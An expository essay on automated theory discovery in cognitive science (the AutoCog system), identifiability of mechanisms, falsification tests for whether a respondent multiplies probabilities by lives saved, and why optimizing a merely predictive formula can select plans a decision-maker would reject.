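Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system called AutoCog that searches for theories and experiments together. Language models write two rival theories as programs and design an experiment for which the programs make different predictions. The system then collects answers from people online, replaces or revises the weaker theory, and repeats the process. Participants chose between two products that several experts of differing reliability had rated.

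Jagadish and colleagues first tested AutoCog on simulated people who followed a known strategy, such as counting the experts in favor of each product. AutoCog started from two wrong theories. After five rounds, the better of its two final theories predicted choices about as well as the true strategy. The researchers also had a language model rate how similar AutoCog's theories were to the true mechanism, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was only .70, even without noise in the choices. That average includes the weaker theory from each run, and a language model's rating is a rough measure, but the result suggests that AutoCog predicted choices more reliably than it identified the mechanisms behind them.

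With 250 real participants and ratings on a numerical scale, AutoCog ended with two theories. In one, each extra point on a rating matters less than the one before. In the other, people treat a rating as satisfactory if it reaches some threshold and unsatisfactory otherwise. The two theories had equal average errors. The researchers preferred the first, partly because the threshold theory predicted nearly even splits for over half of the product pairs.

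They then registered three predictions of the first theory and tested them on new people:

- **Rival theories.** On questions chosen to separate the theories, people agreed with the new theory more often than with each of three older ones, by 26 to 36 percentage points.
- **Low and high ratings.** One product might have ratings of 1, 4, 2 and 2, and another 0, 5, 2 and 2. People preferred products like the first, whose one-point advantage is at the low end of the scale, 58% of the time.
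- **Shifted ratings.** Raising all the ratings by the same amount should weaken a preference, because the differences are then in a range where they matter less. The share choosing the target product fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, with a 95% interval from a rise of 0.3 points to a fall of 6.1.

The third test is an example of selective influence, and its result is weak. More seriously, the three older rivals did not include the threshold theory, which had tied with the winner. A person who counts any rating of at least 1 as satisfactory would also prefer the ratings 1, 4, 2 and 2 to 0, 5, 2 and 2. The follow-up is good evidence against a plain weighted sum, but it leaves the threshold theory largely untested.

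Automation can also waste effort. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) warn that a search may produce different programs that no behavior could tell apart. They suggest requiring the programs to predict brain recordings too. They add that a system rewarded only for finding disagreements will drift toward odd cases that separate the models but reveal little about the mind.

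Before starting such a search, a researcher needs to know whether the data could answer the question. *Position* calls a question about a mechanism *identified* if every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. In its example, Mendel's laws predict that second-generation peas will be round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green in the ratio 9:3:3:1. An explanation without inheritance, in which each pea has independent three-in-four chances of being round and of being yellow, predicts the same ratio. Counting more of these peas can't distinguish the two explanations, but crossing the first generation with wrinkled green plants can, because Mendel's laws then predict equal numbers of all four kinds.

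*Position* also recommends that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should state at least one result that would rule it out.

### Does the respondent multiply?

Here is what that would mean for the claim that a respondent trades lives against probability by multiplying them:

| Test | Multiplication predicts | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen question.** A 90% chance of saving 100, or a 75% chance of saving 200 | The second plan, 150 against 90 | The respondent reliably takes the first |
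| **New setting.** A 90% chance of saving 100, or a 75% chance of saving 110; then halve both chances | The first plan both times | The respondent switches to the second plan after the halving |
| **One component.** Both chances are 50% but hard to read, and the plans save 100 or 500 | Almost always the larger plan | The respondent often takes the smaller plan |

A respondent who follows the safety-first rule would fail all three tests. Someone who takes the safer plan unless the other saves at least three times as many people would fail only the first. It would take one more question to distinguish a respondent who multiplies the chance by the number saved from one who squares the chance first, because both pass all three tests. Given a 90% chance of saving 100 people or a 50% chance of saving 250, the respondent who squares the chance takes the first plan (81 against 62.5), and the one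 who uses the plain product takes the second (125 against 90).

A fourth step is to run the tests on simulated respondents, some of whom multiply and some of whom follow other rules. If the tests classify those who follow other rules as multipliers, passing the tests is poor evidence that real respondents multiply, though this wouldn't show that they don't.

People often fail the second test when the stakes are money. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% of respondents preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the chances were instead 25% for 3,000 and 20% for 4,000, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. No value of the power c can explain this switch. A defender could say that people multiply amounts by distorted probabilities, as in prospect theory, but that is a different claim, and its defender should say which choices would refute it.

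A respondent who passes every test may still be adding logarithms or comparing relative differences. If the respondent is a language model with public weights, the researcher can also swap the activations thought to hold a plan's product. A failed swap would be evidence only against the claim that those activations hold the product, because the model might store it elsewhere.

Much of this work is unnecessary if the formula only has to predict. An emergency service might want to know which of two plans its director will approve next month. An accuracy of 95% may be enough if the plans resemble earlier ones, the director's habits are stable, and someone keeps checking the predictions. *Position* accepts that people can act on partial evidence, as long as they don't claim to have discovered a mechanism.

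Accurate prediction isn't enough when someone uses the formula to search for the best option. Suppose the service has a computer score 10,000 possible plans and carry out the highest-scoring one without asking the director. A plan with a 1% chance of saving 50,000 people scores 500 and beats a plan with a 90% chance of saving 400, which scores 360. A director who follows the safety-first rule would never approve the first plan. The formula could correctly predict the director's judgment on 95% of ordinary pairs and still give the top score to a plan the director would reject, because a search for the highest score favors the unusual plans on which the formula's predictions are wrong.
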